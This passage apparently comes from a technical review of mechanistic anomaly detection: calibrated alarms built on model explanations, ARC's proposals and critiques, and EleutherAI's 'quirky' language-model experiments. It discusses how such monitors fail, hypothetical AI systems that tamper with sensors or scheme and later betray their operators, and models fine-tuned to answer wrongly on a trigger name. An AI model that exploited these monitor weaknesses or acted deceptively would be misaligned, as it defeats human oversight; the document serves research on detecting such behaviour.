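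Schirmer and colleagues saw this trade-off in their experiments. A second model scored each step of a language model's output for safety, and their monitor raised an alarm as soon as a score fell below a calibrated threshold. False alarms stayed within the limit on two datasets of harmful outputs. The monitor caught nearly all the harmful outputs in the first dataset, where the scoring model had been fine-tuned for this kind of detection. It caught fewer than 80% in the other dataset, which contains conversations where people tried to provoke harmful replies. The scores there came from a general-purpose safety classifier.

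On mathematics problems, they also tried using the generating model's own confidence in each word as the signal, which requires no extra computation. With a tolerated false-alarm rate of around 30%, the monitor detected about half the wrong solutions. When the signal came instead from a model trained to check mathematical steps, the monitor detected more than 90%. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), which applies conformal anomaly detection to concepts inside language-model agents, likewise notes that the method's effectiveness depends on the underlying score.

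Anomalies hidden in the calibration set have a similar effect. Suppose 50 of the 999 calibration inputs are anomalies of the kind the alarm is meant to catch, and that such anomalies always score above normal inputs. A new anomaly is then equally likely to take any of the top 51 ranks. A test at 1% flags a new input only if it ranks in the top ten of all 1,000, so it detects about 20% of anomalies, even though the score separates them perfectly from normal inputs.

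### Testing the explanation first

Since a poor explanation costs detection power, operators would want to check it before they build an alarm on it. Most existing checks apply to a whole distribution of inputs. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* gives three strict statistical tests of this kind:

- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
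- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

Two hand-built circuits passed all three tests. Of four circuits found in trained transformers, the induction circuit passed the last two tests and the Python documentation circuit passed only the last. The circuits for names and years in GPT-2 small passed none.

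A circuit can fail the equivalence test and still work well in an alarm, because the test depends only on whether the circuit or the model does better on each input, while an alarm depends on the size of the difference. A circuit that does worse than the model by the same tiny amount on every input fails the test, but its calibration scores are all equally small, so an anomaly would stand out. A circuit that does much better than the model on half the inputs and much worse on the other half passes, even though its scores on normal inputs are huge.

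The same paper has a more flexible test. It measures the difference between circuit and model on each example, then compares the average with those of 100 random circuits. The circuits for names and years did significantly better than random circuits containing 90% as many connections as the whole model, so they capture something real about the model despite failing the strict tests. The difference on each example is essentially a per-input score, but this test uses it to compare explanations on the same data, and an alarm would need to compare inputs under a single explanation.

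This kind of average may also favour the wrong explanation. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size, made by editing known reference circuits, and finds that the one with better average faithfulness sometimes does worse on held-out data. This happened with resampling, zero ablation and mean ablation.

Scores can also look better than they should because some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of each component that sends information through the circuit, instead of only the connections the search selected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In an alarm, those extra connections would lower the scores of normal inputs, but they could also carry an anomalous signal into the scrubbed run.

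For an alarm, a more direct check is to plant anomalies, such as backdoored inputs, and see which explanation detects the most at the intended false-positive rate. Operators would need separate trusted data for this comparison, because choosing an explanation by its calibration scores undermines the calibration.

### When the guarantee fails

The proof needs calibration scores that are representative of the scores of future normal inputs. Reusing data can easily violate this requirement. *ConfHit* (2026), which uses conformal p-values to select computer-generated designs, explicitly requires the scoring function to be trained without the calibration data. Here, the search for an explanation is part of that training. If the search fits the calibration inputs so closely that they all score zero, any normal input that scores above zero gets the smallest possible p-value, and the alarm flags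 it.

The donor pool can cause a milder version of the problem. If a calibration input can serve as its own donor, some of its scrubs change nothing and its score is too low. A new input is never its own donor, so its score isn't lowered in this way.

Overlap is also easy to miss. In one of the benchmarks that Gao used, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the official training data, and 52 of them were in Gao's calibration set. Near-duplicates are also a problem because rephrasings of one request are not independent inputs. On a benchmark of browser tasks, Gao counted only 23 independent task templates for calibration, too few to set a threshold with 95% confidence at a false-positive rate of either 5% or 10%. The method therefore set no threshold and raised no alarms.

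**Repeated testing causes more false alarms.** A detector could test every token a language model produces. If each test has a 1% false-positive rate and the tests are independent, a normal response of 500 tokens has a 99.3% chance ($1 - 0.99^{500}$) of setting off at least one alarm. Gao gives the same calculation for agents that make several attempts at a task, where a 5% rate per attempt becomes 40% over ten attempts.

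The remedy is to calibrate the test on the unit people will investigate. If that unit is a response, operators can score each response by its highest-scoring token and compare that score with those of trusted responses. A test at 1% then flags at most 1% of normal responses on average, regardless of how their tokens are related. Schirmer and colleagues calibrate whole output sequences this way.

Pooling weak evidence across many inputs also requires care. Fisher's method, a standard test for whether a batch contains any anomalies, combines the p-values of all inputs in the batch and assumes they are independent. Conformal p-values aren't independent, because an unlucky calibration set shifts all of them together. Bates and colleagues show that, for large samples with three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, a batch test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has an actual rate of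 20.5%.

Operators who repeatedly check whether their alarm still works, and stop when the results look bad, are also running many tests. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) warns about this for services that answer questions from retrieved documents. The standard guarantee covers a single check planned in advance on one model, so a threshold calibrated before an update has no guarantee for the updated model. An alarm would likewise lose its guarantee if the model were trained further, even if the explanation still seemed to fit.

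**Harder groups of inputs.** A 1% false-alarm rate over all normal inputs can hide a much higher rate in one group. If every false alarm from the parenthesis checker fell on balanced strings, which make up 26% of the data, the alarm would flag 3.8% of them and no unbalanced ones. Gao found a similar concentration on AgentDojo, where one detector had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack. All of its false alarms came from those tasks.

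Calibrating each group separately solves this, but only when the groups are known in advance. *GridAnchor* (2026) does this for claims that AI agents make about energy systems. It sorts the claims into six classes, such as voltage and storage, and compares each new claim only with calibration claims of the same class. The false-positive limit then holds within each class, but every class needs enough calibration data of its own.

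**Distribution shift.** The most serious problem is that new inputs may come from a different distribution than the calibration set. Gao's thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate on AgentDojo produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. Random variation doesn't plausibly explain the excess, because without a shift there would be only about a 0.2% chance of a rate of 18.7% or more.

Explanations based on circuits may be especially sensitive to shift. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, a small circuit for the name task in GPT-2, found on sentences with two people, scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. The first score was already poor, but calibrating an alarm on two-person sentences would not account for the further drop. Wu and colleagues point out that people can phrase a task in effectively unlimited ways, so no collection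 of trusted sentences will cover all the circuits a model might use. They also tested models trained with mostly zero weights, hoping these would reuse one circuit for every phrasing, but the models still used different ones.

If a shift changes only how often each kind of input occurs, statisticians can correct for it by giving more weight to calibration inputs of the kinds that have become more common. *ConfHit* mentions extensions of conformal p-values for this case. The correction requires an estimate of how the proportions have changed, and it can't supply scores for kinds of input missing from the trusted data.

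The false-positive rate has no guaranteed limit for harmless inputs of a new kind. The p-value measures how unusual an input's score is under the trusted distribution, so a new kind of harmless request can get a p-value as low as an attack's. A larger calibration set from the trusted distribution will only make the threshold for familiar inputs more precise.

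## Christiano's rule: judging an input by the least favourable explanation

A calibrated alarm still depends on which explanation its operators choose, and several can fit the same trusted data. "The diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond" fit equally well, but only the first fails if a burglar takes the diamond and the camera still shows one. To avoid this choice, Christiano proposes in the appendix to ARC's 2022 post that the detector consider every explanation that accounts for nearly all of the behaviour on trusted data, then judge the new input by the one that accounts for it least.

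### A budget for bad reasons

Christiano begins with a simplified case in which the behaviour, "the diamond appears safe", has $N$ disjoint reasons, so exactly one of them produces it each time. Reason $k$ produces the behaviour with probability $p_k$. Some reasons are bad, such as tampering with the cameras or swapping the diamond for a fake, but nobody knows which. Operators who prepared their data carefully may still be confident that the bad reasons together produce at most a small share $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) of the behaviour. They can't assume the share is zero. Even if the dataset contains no tampering, tampering has some probability under the distribution the data came from, so the best explanation of the behaviour will include it.

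A set of reasons $S$ is "plausibly good" if it explains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the behaviour on trusted data:

$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\,(p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_N).$$

The score of a new input $x$ is the least that any such set explains of it:

$$m(x) = \min_{S\ \text{plausibly good}} \big(\text{fraction of the behaviour on } x \text{ that } S \text{ explains}\big).$$

If the score is low, operators assume the worst. For example, when they use the model to choose a plan for protecting the diamond, they reject the plan.

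As an invented example, suppose there are four reasons with shares of 50%, 30%, 19% and 1%, and $\varepsilon$ is 2%.

| Reason | Share of the behaviour | Share explained without it | Can a plausibly good set omit it? | Input with this reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | No | Accepted |
| 2 | 30% | 70% | No | Accepted |
| 3 | 19% | 81% | No | Accepted |
| 4 | 1% | 99% | Yes | Flagged |

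Only two sets of reasons explain at least 98% of the behaviour: all four, and the first three. Both contain reason 3, so an input with that reason scores 1. The second set omits reason 4, so an input with that reason scores 0.

In this simple setting, the rule never misses a bad reason if $\varepsilon$ is large enough. The good reasons together then explain at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the behaviour, so they form one of the plausibly good sets. That set explains nothing about an input that a bad reason produced, so the input scores 0, even though nobody knows which set is the right one. An input produced by a reason missing from the explanation also scores 0, because no set contains that reason. But if reason 4 is tampering and the operators set $\varepsilon$ to 0.5%, every plausibly good set includes reason 4, so the rule misses the tampering.

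Several reasons can contribute to one input. If reason 4 supplies 60% of the effect and reason 1 supplies the rest, the input scores 0.4, and operators need a threshold. Finding the minimum then means choosing which reasons to drop, within a budget of $\varepsilon$, to lose as much of the effect as possible. In the comments on ARC's post, Christiano points out that the searches for an explanation and for a sub-explanation are problems in NP, so a proposed answer is quick to check. Operators could therefore verify a sub-explanation without trusting the program that found it.

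### How many normal inputs the rule flags

A plausibly good set can omit reason $k$ exactly when that reason's share of the behaviour is no more than $\varepsilon$. If $q_k$ is this share, and we ignore the few bad inputs in the trusted data, then

$$\text{false-positive rate} \;\approx \sum_{\substack{k\ \text{good} \\ q_k \le \varepsilon}} q_k.$$

The rule flags every normal input whose reason is rarer than the budget $\varepsilon$. In the example above, the false positive rate is 1% if reason 4 is harmless, but it can be much higher than $\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1%, one common reason produces half of the behaviour, and a hundred others produce 0.5% each. The rule then flags half of all normal inputs.

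No plausibly good set omits more than two of those hundred reasons. The rate is so high because the rule picks a new set for each input, and for every rare reason there is a set that leaves it out. If operators committed to one plausibly good set in advance, they would flag at most 1% of inputs, but they would have to guess which reasons were bad. More generally, if each of $M$ sub-explanations fails on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of normal inputs, together they flag at most a share $M\varepsilon$ of those inputs. Christiano lists limiting the number of sub-explanations among the problems ARC would have to solve.

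In Christiano's own, more extreme example, the budget is one in a billion and a billion equally important factors produce the behaviour, perhaps a billion different types of object permanence. If the diamond appears safe because of type 79,927,168, the rule can't distinguish that from tampering. ARC's post calls such errors "quantitatively mild and extremely manageable". Yet by the formula above, the false-positive rate here is 100%, because every reason has a share of exactly $\varepsilon$. The errors are mild only if reasons rarer than the budget make up little of the model's normal behaviour, and nobody has measured that for a real network.

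Christiano offers two remedies. One is to make $\varepsilon$ small enough, which requires a lot of data, and cleaner data, because $\varepsilon$ still has to cover all the bad reasons. If operators check $n$ independent examples and find no tampering, they can be 95% confident only that the tampering rate is below about $3/n$, so an $\varepsilon$ of one in a billion would take about three billion checked examples.

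A smaller budget may also help slowly. Suppose a behaviour has 10,000 harmless reasons, and the second is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. The formula gives these rates:

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Normal inputs flagged |
|---|---|
| 1% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 23% |
| 0.001% | 0% |

The other remedy is to ask the AI for a distribution of plans that resembles the normal distribution of reasons. Suppose it proposes 10,000 plans, and the four reasons from the first example produce 5,000, 3,000, 1,900 and 100 of them. The last 100 are suspicious when judged one at a time, but not as part of the batch, because every plausibly good set explains at least 99% of the plans, as it does on trusted data. If all 10,000 plans relied on reason 4, a plausibly good set could explain none of them. However, if reason 4 were the bad one, 100 plans involving tampering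 would pass. This remedy also doesn't suit a monitor whose operators can't control which inputs arrive.

### Picking terms from a sum

ARC generalises the rule because real explanations don't come as lists of disjoint reasons. Researchers find an explanation $\pi$ of the behaviour on trusted data. A sub-explanation keeps only some of the mechanisms in $\pi$, and it is plausibly good if it still explains $1-\varepsilon$ of that behaviour. The new input's score is the smallest effect that any plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for.

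Everything then depends on what counts as a sub-explanation. Christiano wants the choice to resemble picking terms from a sum, and not training a classifier that can label individual cases as good or bad however it likes. A classifier could adopt the rule "the usual mechanisms, except on this input", which would fit the trusted data perfectly and fail on the one input under test. Operators could construct such a rule for any input, so the detector would flag everything. (The post words the danger the other way round, as always being able to explain a given instance, but under a minimum the harmful case is always being able to fail.)

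Causal scrubbing makes this easy to see, because an interpretation graph can contain any computable feature. Take the model with two routes to the same output, and suppose the explanation is that one part detects feature A. Replace A with "A, but reversed on input $x^*$". The new feature matches A on every trusted input, so the explanation gets the same score. On $x^*$, however, scrubbing selects donors with the wrong value of A, and the scrubbed output contradicts the real one. A family of scrubbing hypotheses therefore has to be restricted, for example to versions of one explanation that relabel some of its "important" nodes as "irrelevant".

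With that restriction, Christiano's rule can use even an explanation that calls both routes important, which never raises an alarm on its own. On trusted data, this explanation works equally well without the second route but recovers nothing without the first. The plausibly good explanations are therefore "both routes matter" and "only the first matters", and the latter fails when the second route produces the output alone. Operators no longer have to know in advance which parts to leave out, but the parts have to be separable, and neither route can be dropped separately if a single node computes "A or B".

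Two components of a network may also back each other up, so that the behaviour survives losing either one but not both. Operators then can't add up the effects of single omissions and have to scrub combinations of mechanisms, and 30 mechanisms have about a billion subsets. Redwood Research's best explanation of the parenthesis checker recovered 93% of the loss, so no version of it can meet a budget that requires explaining 99% of the behaviour. ARC's definition compares what a set of reasons explains with what all the reasons explain together, so operators could instead require a sub-explanation to keep 99% of what the full explanation recovers. The missing 7% would remain as noise in every score.

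### Calibrating the minimum

With scrubbing, explaining the least of an input means having the largest mismatch between the scrubbed and real outputs. If $H_\varepsilon$ is the family of plausibly good explanations and $s_h(x)$ is the per-input score under explanation $h$, the rule becomes

$$s_{\max}(x) = \max_{h \in H_\varepsilon} s_h(x).$$

If operators calibrated each of 20 explanations separately to flag 1% of normal inputs, together they would flag about 18%, assuming their errors were independent. Operators therefore have to calibrate the maximum score across explanations, by computing it on every calibration input. The search for explanations must also be the same for every input, because searching harder for a failing explanation on suspicious inputs would make the comparison with the calibration scores unfair. With 999 calibration inputs, 20 explanations and 100 scrubs each, calibration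 takes about two million scrubbed runs.

Calibration doesn't solve the problem in the example with a hundred reasons at 0.5% each. Half of the calibration inputs fail completely under some plausibly good explanation. Tampering does too, so its p-value is about 0.5, and a test at the 1% level would never flag it.

### A clever defence is also unusual

Rare reasons at least occur in the trusted data, but operators may also want the AI to do something new, which Christiano considers a more severe problem. If the trusted data contains no robberies, a clever defence of the diamond is as unusual as tampering. The detector "may work too well", in the words of ARC's post, and flag the defence too.

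A commenter on ARC's post thought this case was typical. The commenter argued that if an AI proposes a new drug for a cancer with no earlier cure, the drug can't work "for the normal reason". Christiano replied that the normal reason should apply to a different step. Operators want the patient to appear healthy on camera because the patient is healthy, which is the normal reason, but the patient's health itself can have an unusual cause. The commenter had already allowed that this might work for patients but doubted that it would for something like a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to capture its energy, since nobody has seen a successful one.

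Christiano also argues that an alarm with this flaw would still be useful. An AI restricted to familiar mechanisms can use them in ways that no person could devise. If the concern is deception, operators can flag every unfamiliar situation, shut the system down and retrain it on that input. He adds that this may not be enough when even a temporary shutdown would cause a catastrophe, or when nobody can properly supervise the flagged cases.

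ARC's proposed fix uses the pressure plate under the diamond as a second sensor and looks for the point where the causal histories of the two readings meet. ARC turns this into a stricter version of the rule:

1. Take the explanations that capture at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the tendency of the camera and the plate to look undisturbed together on trusted data.
2. Keep only those that also explain each reading separately on the new input.
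3. Among these, find the one that explains the least of the agreement between the two readings on the new input.

Suppose a robber tampers with both sensors. An explanation can include the links from tampering to the camera and to the plate, but leave out the link from tampering to the agreement between them. Leaving it out barely weakens the explanation on trusted data, where tampering causes hardly any of the agreement. On the robber's input, the explanation then accounts for each reading but not for their agreement, so the input is suspicious.

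Now suppose the AI stops the robber. Every permitted explanation has to include the link from the defence to the diamond's safety, to explain the camera reading on the new input, and the link from the diamond's safety to the agreement between the sensors, to explain the trusted data. Together, these links explain why the readings agree there too, so the detector accepts the defence.

The fix has two limits. The readings have to vary in the trusted data, because if both sensors always look undisturbed, there is no correlation to explain. And if a thief leaves a fake with the right appearance and weight, the two readings have a real common cause, the object on the plate. Christiano's answer to the second problem is that the world contains far more relationships than two sensors can capture, and that each one narrows down what "the diamond is safe" can mean.

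ARC also suggested a small test in a grid world where a robot and a robber push rocks and a diamond around, two cameras record colours, and a plate measures weight. The detector has to distinguish cases where the diamond stays in place from cases where diamond-coloured objects are in front of the cameras and something of the right weight is on the plate. Christiano expected an ordinary trained classifier to do this, but considered it a non-trivial test for explanation-based anomaly detection.

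### Nanobots and drilling machines

The most detailed criticism comes from David Matolcsi, who worked on ARC's theory until January 2025 and then wrote a sequence of posts about the obstacles in ARC's plans. ARC's blog directs readers to these posts.

Matolcsi imagines a robber who attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots. The AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, and the diamond drops back into place. It is hard to see how a detector could treat this as the usual explanation and still flag camera tampering as an anomaly. According to Matolcsi, others at ARC agreed that such outlandish cases would cause false alarms but expected them to be rare. Matolcsi expected false alarms constantly, whenever a robber used a somewhat different drilling machine. He also doubted that the disagreement was meaningful, because nobody had an algorithm whose behaviour they could predict.

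ARC often assumed an easier setting, called safe distillation, to avoid the question of what counts as an anomaly. A slow, trusted model defines the right answers, a fast, untrusted model learns to reproduce them, and the detector must flag inputs on which the two would disagree, without running the slow model. Matolcsi was pessimistic about this setting too. A strong chess network and an exhaustive search of all possible games often choose the same move, but their internal steps may not correspond in any way that could be used to build an explanation.

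For benign novelty in general, ARC had moved on to an idea that Matolcsi regards as a descendant of the two-sensor fix. Tampering is fragile. If an AI honestly defends the diamond and someone deletes half of its actions, the thief may succeed, but all the cameras will show an empty vault. If the AI tampers with two cameras and someone deletes the action that deals with one of them, the cameras contradict each other. A detector could therefore ask the model to predict the results of many partial plans and flag any plan for which some part produces an incoherent picture. Matolcsi thought this clever but saw four difficulties:

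- **Nobody knows how to do it within ARC's framework.** Deleting parts of a plan, or adding noise to a model's activations, is a promising experiment in its own right, but Matolcsi couldn't see why it needed ARC's kind of explanation.
- **There are too many partial plans.** A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion subsets. This worried Matolcsi least, since an efficient search could probably find the revealing ones.
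- **The AI can delegate.** If it hires people to tamper with the cameras, deleting some of its actions will probably make the whole scheme succeed or fail, without an incoherent picture in between. ARC's hope was to delete parts of the explanation instead, such as "the hired people will tamper with this camera". But an honest plan's explanation includes facts such as "gravity is constant", and Matolcsi had no idea what the model would predict without that one.
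- **The robber may tamper too.** If the AI protects every camera from a robber, deleting half of its actions leaves half of the cameras unprotected. The picture becomes incoherent, and the detector flags an honest defence. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

The last difficulty most undermines the proposal's purpose, which was to let unfamiliar defences through. The proposal fails when the AI is defending the sensors as well as the diamond.

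### Betrayal for the usual reason

Matolcsi's other objection concerns a model that schemes, behaving well in training only because this helps it gain power later. When it finally betrays its operators, it does so for the same reason it behaved well, which is that the action best serves its long-term goal. A definition of "the usual reason" broad enough to cover ordinary variation may therefore cover the betrayal, while one narrow enough to exclude the betrayal may also exclude many harmless inputs. The model may also have subverted its operators in small, unnoticed ways during training, in which case the betrayal isn't wholly new.

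Christiano answered a version of this in 2022. Vikrant Varma objected in the comments on ARC's post that deceptive reasoning could be one of the causes of a model's outputs in training, and would therefore be part of the explanation $\pi$. Christiano replied by breaking the reasoning into steps. Suppose the model chooses whether to tell the truth or turn on its operators, and on trusted data it always decides to tell the truth. A good explanation has to include this decision. But replacing the decision with the constant "tell the truth" changes nothing on trusted data, so a sub-explanation with the constant is plausibly good. When the model later decides to lie and predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault, that sub-explanation doesn't account for the prediction, and the detector flags it.

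Christiano describes the replacement as setting the decision to its average over the training data. Resampling would have the same effect, because the decision is the same in every trusted donor. The reply requires a change only in one step between the model's underlying goal and its output, not in the goal itself.

The budget $\varepsilon$ determines how much Matolcsi's point about earlier subversion matters. Suppose it is 0.1%. If the model deceived its operators on one training input in 10,000, replacing the decision with a constant still explains 99.99% of the behaviour, and the detector flags a later lie. If it deceived them on one in 100, the constant explains only 99%, which is below the required 99.9%. No plausibly good sub-explanation can then use the constant, and the detector may treat a later lie as normal.

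The reply relies on the narrow definition of a usual reason, so it doesn't remove false alarms from harmless checks that never varied in training, such as the date check in Xu's example. It also assumes the decision is a distinct step that an explanation can isolate, which nobody has demonstrated in a model that schemes.

Ramana Kumar raised a related worry in the same discussion. An explanation of a network describes its circuits rather than diamonds, so what looks like object permanence might be a group of circuits that behaves that way on the training data and keeps operating after the diamond has gone. Christiano replied that it doesn't matter if some explanations cover both the trusted data and the theft, as long as one covers the trusted data and not the theft. He asked for a concrete case in which no such explanation exists, said he couldn't find one, and tentatively believed that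 none was possible.

To make that belief testable, Christiano proposed the principle that whenever a computation can produce the same output by two clearly distinct mechanisms, an efficient algorithm can tell which one produced it. One of his examples is a test for prime numbers that checks whether $x^n$ and $x$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Every prime passes, but so do rare composite numbers called Carmichael numbers, such as 561. A number that passes is usually prime but occasionally passes by coincidence, and a small change to the test distinguishes the two cases. In 2022, Christiano knew of no counterexample to the principle, but he had no proof or formal statement of it.

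Kumar also called the approach unfalsifiable, because it seemed to define "the model knows the diamond is gone" as "the usual explanation doesn't apply". Christiano disagreed. He thought researchers could look for cases where a model intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms but no explanation separates them, and that once they had a working method, they could test it on backdoors and tampered sensors.

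### Where ARC's programme stands

ARC doesn't have a working method yet. In 2022, it spent about a third of its research on using explanations to detect anomalies, focusing on backdoors in models simple enough that its early methods could predict the models' variance. When Matolcsi's posts appeared in 2025, someone at ARC replied that false positives in anomaly detection were among the main objections, and that the short-term priority was the narrower goal of explaining neural networks at all.

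By June 2026, anomaly detection was "mostly on the back burner" at ARC, according to Michael Winer's overview of its research. Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it, and doubts that anyone at ARC can spell out how it would work, though many of Winer's colleagues remain optimistic. The overview describes a working version as a cure for both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (earning a good score by means the model's designers didn't intend).

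ARC's main plan no longer depends on Christiano's rule. ARC wants to record structure as training adds it to a model, use that record to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The estimate is a probability over a whole distribution of inputs instead of a judgement about a single input. So far, ARC has made progress on much simpler systems. It has an algorithm that estimates the average output of randomly weighted networks more efficiently than running them on random samples, and it has launched a public contest to improve such estimates.

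ARC has changed its plans since Matolcsi's critique in a way that bears on the scheming objection. ARC used to expect to take some facts about a model as given in its explanations, and Matolcsi feared that "the model behaves nicely when asked" might become one of them. The decision to behave nicely would then never appear as a step that a sub-explanation could replace. ARC now intends to explain everything inside the computation and take only facts about the input data as given. This makes finding explanations a more ambitious task, which has to succeed before anyone can apply Christiano's rule.

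Christiano describes the same order of work. He still believes that explanations will help define training objectives in terms of the causes of what the sensors show, but according to a footnote in *Returning to ARC*, little recent work has gone into this because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

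## Language models with two ways of answering: the "quirky" model experiments

Researchers can test an anomaly detector without a finished theory of explanations if they have a model with two known ways of answering. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. Every prompt names a character, and the model learns to answer correctly when the character is Alice and to follow a fixed but faulty rule when it is Bob.

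The rules imitate plausible mistakes:

- Asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob says yes if it lies east of Greenwich.
- Asked whether a city has more than 30,000 people, Bob says yes if it is in one of the ten most populous countries.
- Asked whether a sum is correct, Bob says yes only if the first digit is one higher than it should be.
- Asked whether a review is positive, Bob says yes if it contains any of 2,000 positive words.
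- Asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob looks for negation words such as "not" and "nobody".
- Asked whether an answer to a science question is right, Bob says yes if it appears in the accompanying passage.

The trusted data consists of Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions. The detector must then distinguish Bob's prompts from Alice's on the hardest quarter, without having trained on any of Bob's. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's easy answers but need the detector for answers that are too hard to check.

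### When Bob is right

Bob's rules often give the correct answer. In the hemisphere task, for example:

| City | Alice's answer (correct) | Bob's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | Yes | Yes |
| New York | Yes | No |
| Sydney | No | Yes |
| Rio de Janeiro | No | No |

A detector could flag Bob's answers about New York and Sydney by checking whether they conflict with what the model represents internally as true. Bob's answers about Tokyo and Rio are correct, so there is no such conflict, and the only anomaly is how the model reached them. These cases are the best test of whether a detector responds to the mechanism, so later experiments report a separate AUROC for questions on which Alice and Bob agree.

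### Distance from Alice's normal pattern

In the 2023 experiment, the detector used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations. Mallen and colleagues trained one probe on each layer to predict Alice's answer. Each prompt then produced a list $x$ with one number per layer, the log-odds that the layer's probe gave to one of the two answers. From Alice's easy questions, they calculated the mean of these lists, $\mu$, and their covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The anomaly score was the Mahalanobis distance:

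$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

For a single number, the Mahalanobis distance is its distance from the mean in standard deviations. For several numbers, it also accounts for the correlations between them. Suppose the outputs of probes on two neighbouring layers each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The distance is about 2.1 if both outputs are 2 above their means, but about 8.9 if one is 2 above and the other 2 below, because the two rarely move in opposite directions.

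Such a conflict is plausible when Bob is wrong. In Bob's prompts, probes on the middle layers usually still tracked the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output.

The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe, and scores were nearly perfect on most tasks where the model had learned to treat the two characters very differently. But every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could succeed by recognising the name.

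EleutherAI, the research group that led the original work, made the task harder by using 16 names like Alice, which call for correct answers, and 16 like Bob, which call for Bob's rule. The trusted data contains only four of the Alice-like names. The test uses the other 12, along with 12 Bob-like names, so an unfamiliar name no longer signals an anomaly. The researchers thought this might make little difference, since a probe that predicts an answer shouldn't depend on the name. But detection became significantly worse, which suggests that the earlier detector had relied partly on the name.

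They then applied the Mahalanobis distance directly to the activations, without probes. They also tried the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. It can work better than the Mahalanobis distance when normal activations form several clusters.

### Measuring effects instead of activations

An activation can be unusual without affecting the answer. To estimate effects, EleutherAI used attribution patching, a fast approximation to ablation. Let $S(x)$ be the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No" on prompt $x$, let $a_h(x)$ be the activation of attention head $h$, and let $\bar a_h$ be that head's mean activation. The estimated effect of replacing the activation with its mean is

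$$\Delta_h(x) \approx \big(\bar a_h - a_h(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_h}(x).$$

The bracketed term is the change in the head's activation, and the gradient measures how quickly the answer responds to small changes in that activation. Suppose a head's activation is a single number that equals 3 on a new prompt and averages 1, and the gradient is 0.5. Replacing the activation with its mean would lower $S$ by about 1. If the same replacement lowers $S$ by only 0.1 on average on trusted prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the effect on the new prompt is 4.5 standard deviations from the trusted average. The detector estimates this effect for every head, then applies the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor to the set of effects.

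This comes close to asking whether a part that hardly matters on trusted data matters on the new input. It also has a closer connection to resampling than the use of a mean suggests. Because the formula is linear in the replacement value, putting in the activations of many random trusted donors and averaging the results gives the same answer as putting in their mean. (The write-ups don't specify which inputs supply the mean, but a detector that trains only on trusted data would have to take it from there.)

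However, the average is signed, so donors that raise $S$ can cancel out donors that lower it. This can't happen in a per-input score that averages the size of each mismatch. The gradient can also be misleading for large changes, because it describes the network only near its current activations.

The larger difference from causal scrubbing is that attribution patching doesn't test an explanation. It estimates the effect of changing one head at a time, without requiring anyone to claim that any head is irrelevant or to check that claim on trusted data.

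EleutherAI tried several variations, including one that replaced only the part of the activation along the ten directions in which activations vary most. Another, called probe shift, subtracted the estimated effect on a probe in an intermediate layer from the effect on the model's output.

In a separate experiment, the researchers looked for the place where the model switches between Alice and Bob. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the character and estimated the effect of swapping the signal on each connection between components. On several tasks, a connection between two late MLPs (the blocks that process each position in the text separately) had a large effect. This method requires known examples of Bob, so it can't serve as a detector. The attribution detectors could not have found a connection between MLPs, because they measured only attention heads.

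### Which detectors worked

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, by David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose, compares the detectors on Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the AUROC averaged over tasks, both for all questions and for only those where Bob's rule gives the correct answer.

| Detector | Mistral, all | Mistral, Bob right | Llama, all | Llama, Bob right |
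|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Attributions, Mahalanobis | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Attributions, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Activations, quantum entropy | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The last detector has an advantage because it can also use the unlabelled test prompts to find directions in which the prompts vary more than the trusted data. This method suits operators who can collect suspicious cases and examine them later, but not those who have to catch the first one.

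The detectors do about as well when Bob is right as they do overall, so they don't depend on wrong answers.

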